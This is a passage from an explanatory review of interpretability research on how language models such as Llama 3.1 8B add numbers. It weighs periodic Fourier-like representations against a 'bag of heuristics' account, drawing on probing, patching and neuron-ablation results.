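The model represents the sum itself periodically, but with the periods of decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for sines and cosines on plain addition and recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Changing these components in a month, weekday or hour problem steered the model to the answer for a different sum. They had to scale the components up tenfold for this to work, so the steered vectors may have been far from those the model normally produces, a weakness the patching experiments don't share.

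These results change the interpretation of the weekday and month circles but do not contradict the earlier interventions. Engels and colleagues altered the vector at the input token, where the circle represents the input day or month. They did not show that the model computes the answer by rotating around that circle, and Llama 3.1 8B does not seem to. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model and only forward addition, so other models may rotate around the circle.

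### Heuristics or trigonometry

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single method. These heuristics are simple rules in individual neurons, each of which raises the scores of some plausible answers. In Llama 3 8B, for example, one neuron responds to subtraction problems whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. The model needs many such rules together to single out the right answer.

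The researchers used patching to locate the relevant parts of the model and found that about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough in the middle and late MLPs. They compared the inputs that activate each neuron with the inputs that a simple rule would pick out, and counted an overlap above 60% as a match. This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. About 45% of the important neurons for an operation were unique to it. Results were similar for GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 70B.

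Nikankin and colleagues agree that the Fourier features in the 2024 study are significant but think they are one part of a more complex mechanism. They also point out that the main model in that study had been fine-tuned on arithmetic, which could have led it to learn a method that models without this fine-tuning don't use.

The later evidence from models without fine-tuning answers the second objection but only partly settles the first. Many neurons can be described as either heuristics or waves. For example, a neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 4, and promotes numbers ending in 4, follows a simple rule but also has period 10. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 resembles part of a slow wave. So neither a high rate of matches to simple rules nor a good fit to waves favors the heuristic or the trigonometric account over the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark also allow that the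 Clock algorithm could be one of several methods at work.

The accounts differ on whether neurons with the same period should be coordinated. If the neurons implemented unrelated rules, there would be no reason to expect coordination. In the trigonometric account, their combined output should be a point at the correct angle on a circle.

Feucht and colleagues found neurons combining in this way in the layer-18 MLP of Llama 3.1 8B. They identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, that write to the subspace for the sum. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle for its period. For "four hours after 18:00", the contributions within a group add up to a vector that points to 22 on the group's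 circle.

The neurons may also compute the missing products. Llama's MLP multiplies two values computed from its input, called the gate and the up projection. For calendar and clock problems, about 17 of the 28 neurons receive one number mainly through the gate and the other through the up projection. In one period-5 neuron, the gate responds when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the up projection responds when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5. The group as a whole computes the sum mod 5, although this neuron alone looks like a rule for one combination of remainders, much as the heuristics account would predict.

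For plain addition, all 28 neurons mix both inputs in both readings, so the same clean split does not appear. Two of the neurons handle parity, and removing only those two shifted probability from the correct month to neighbouring months with the wrong parity. Either account could explain that error. A researcher could distinguish between the accounts by checking whether each group of neurons points to the correct angle for every pair of inputs, or only for pairs that strongly activate one of its neurons.
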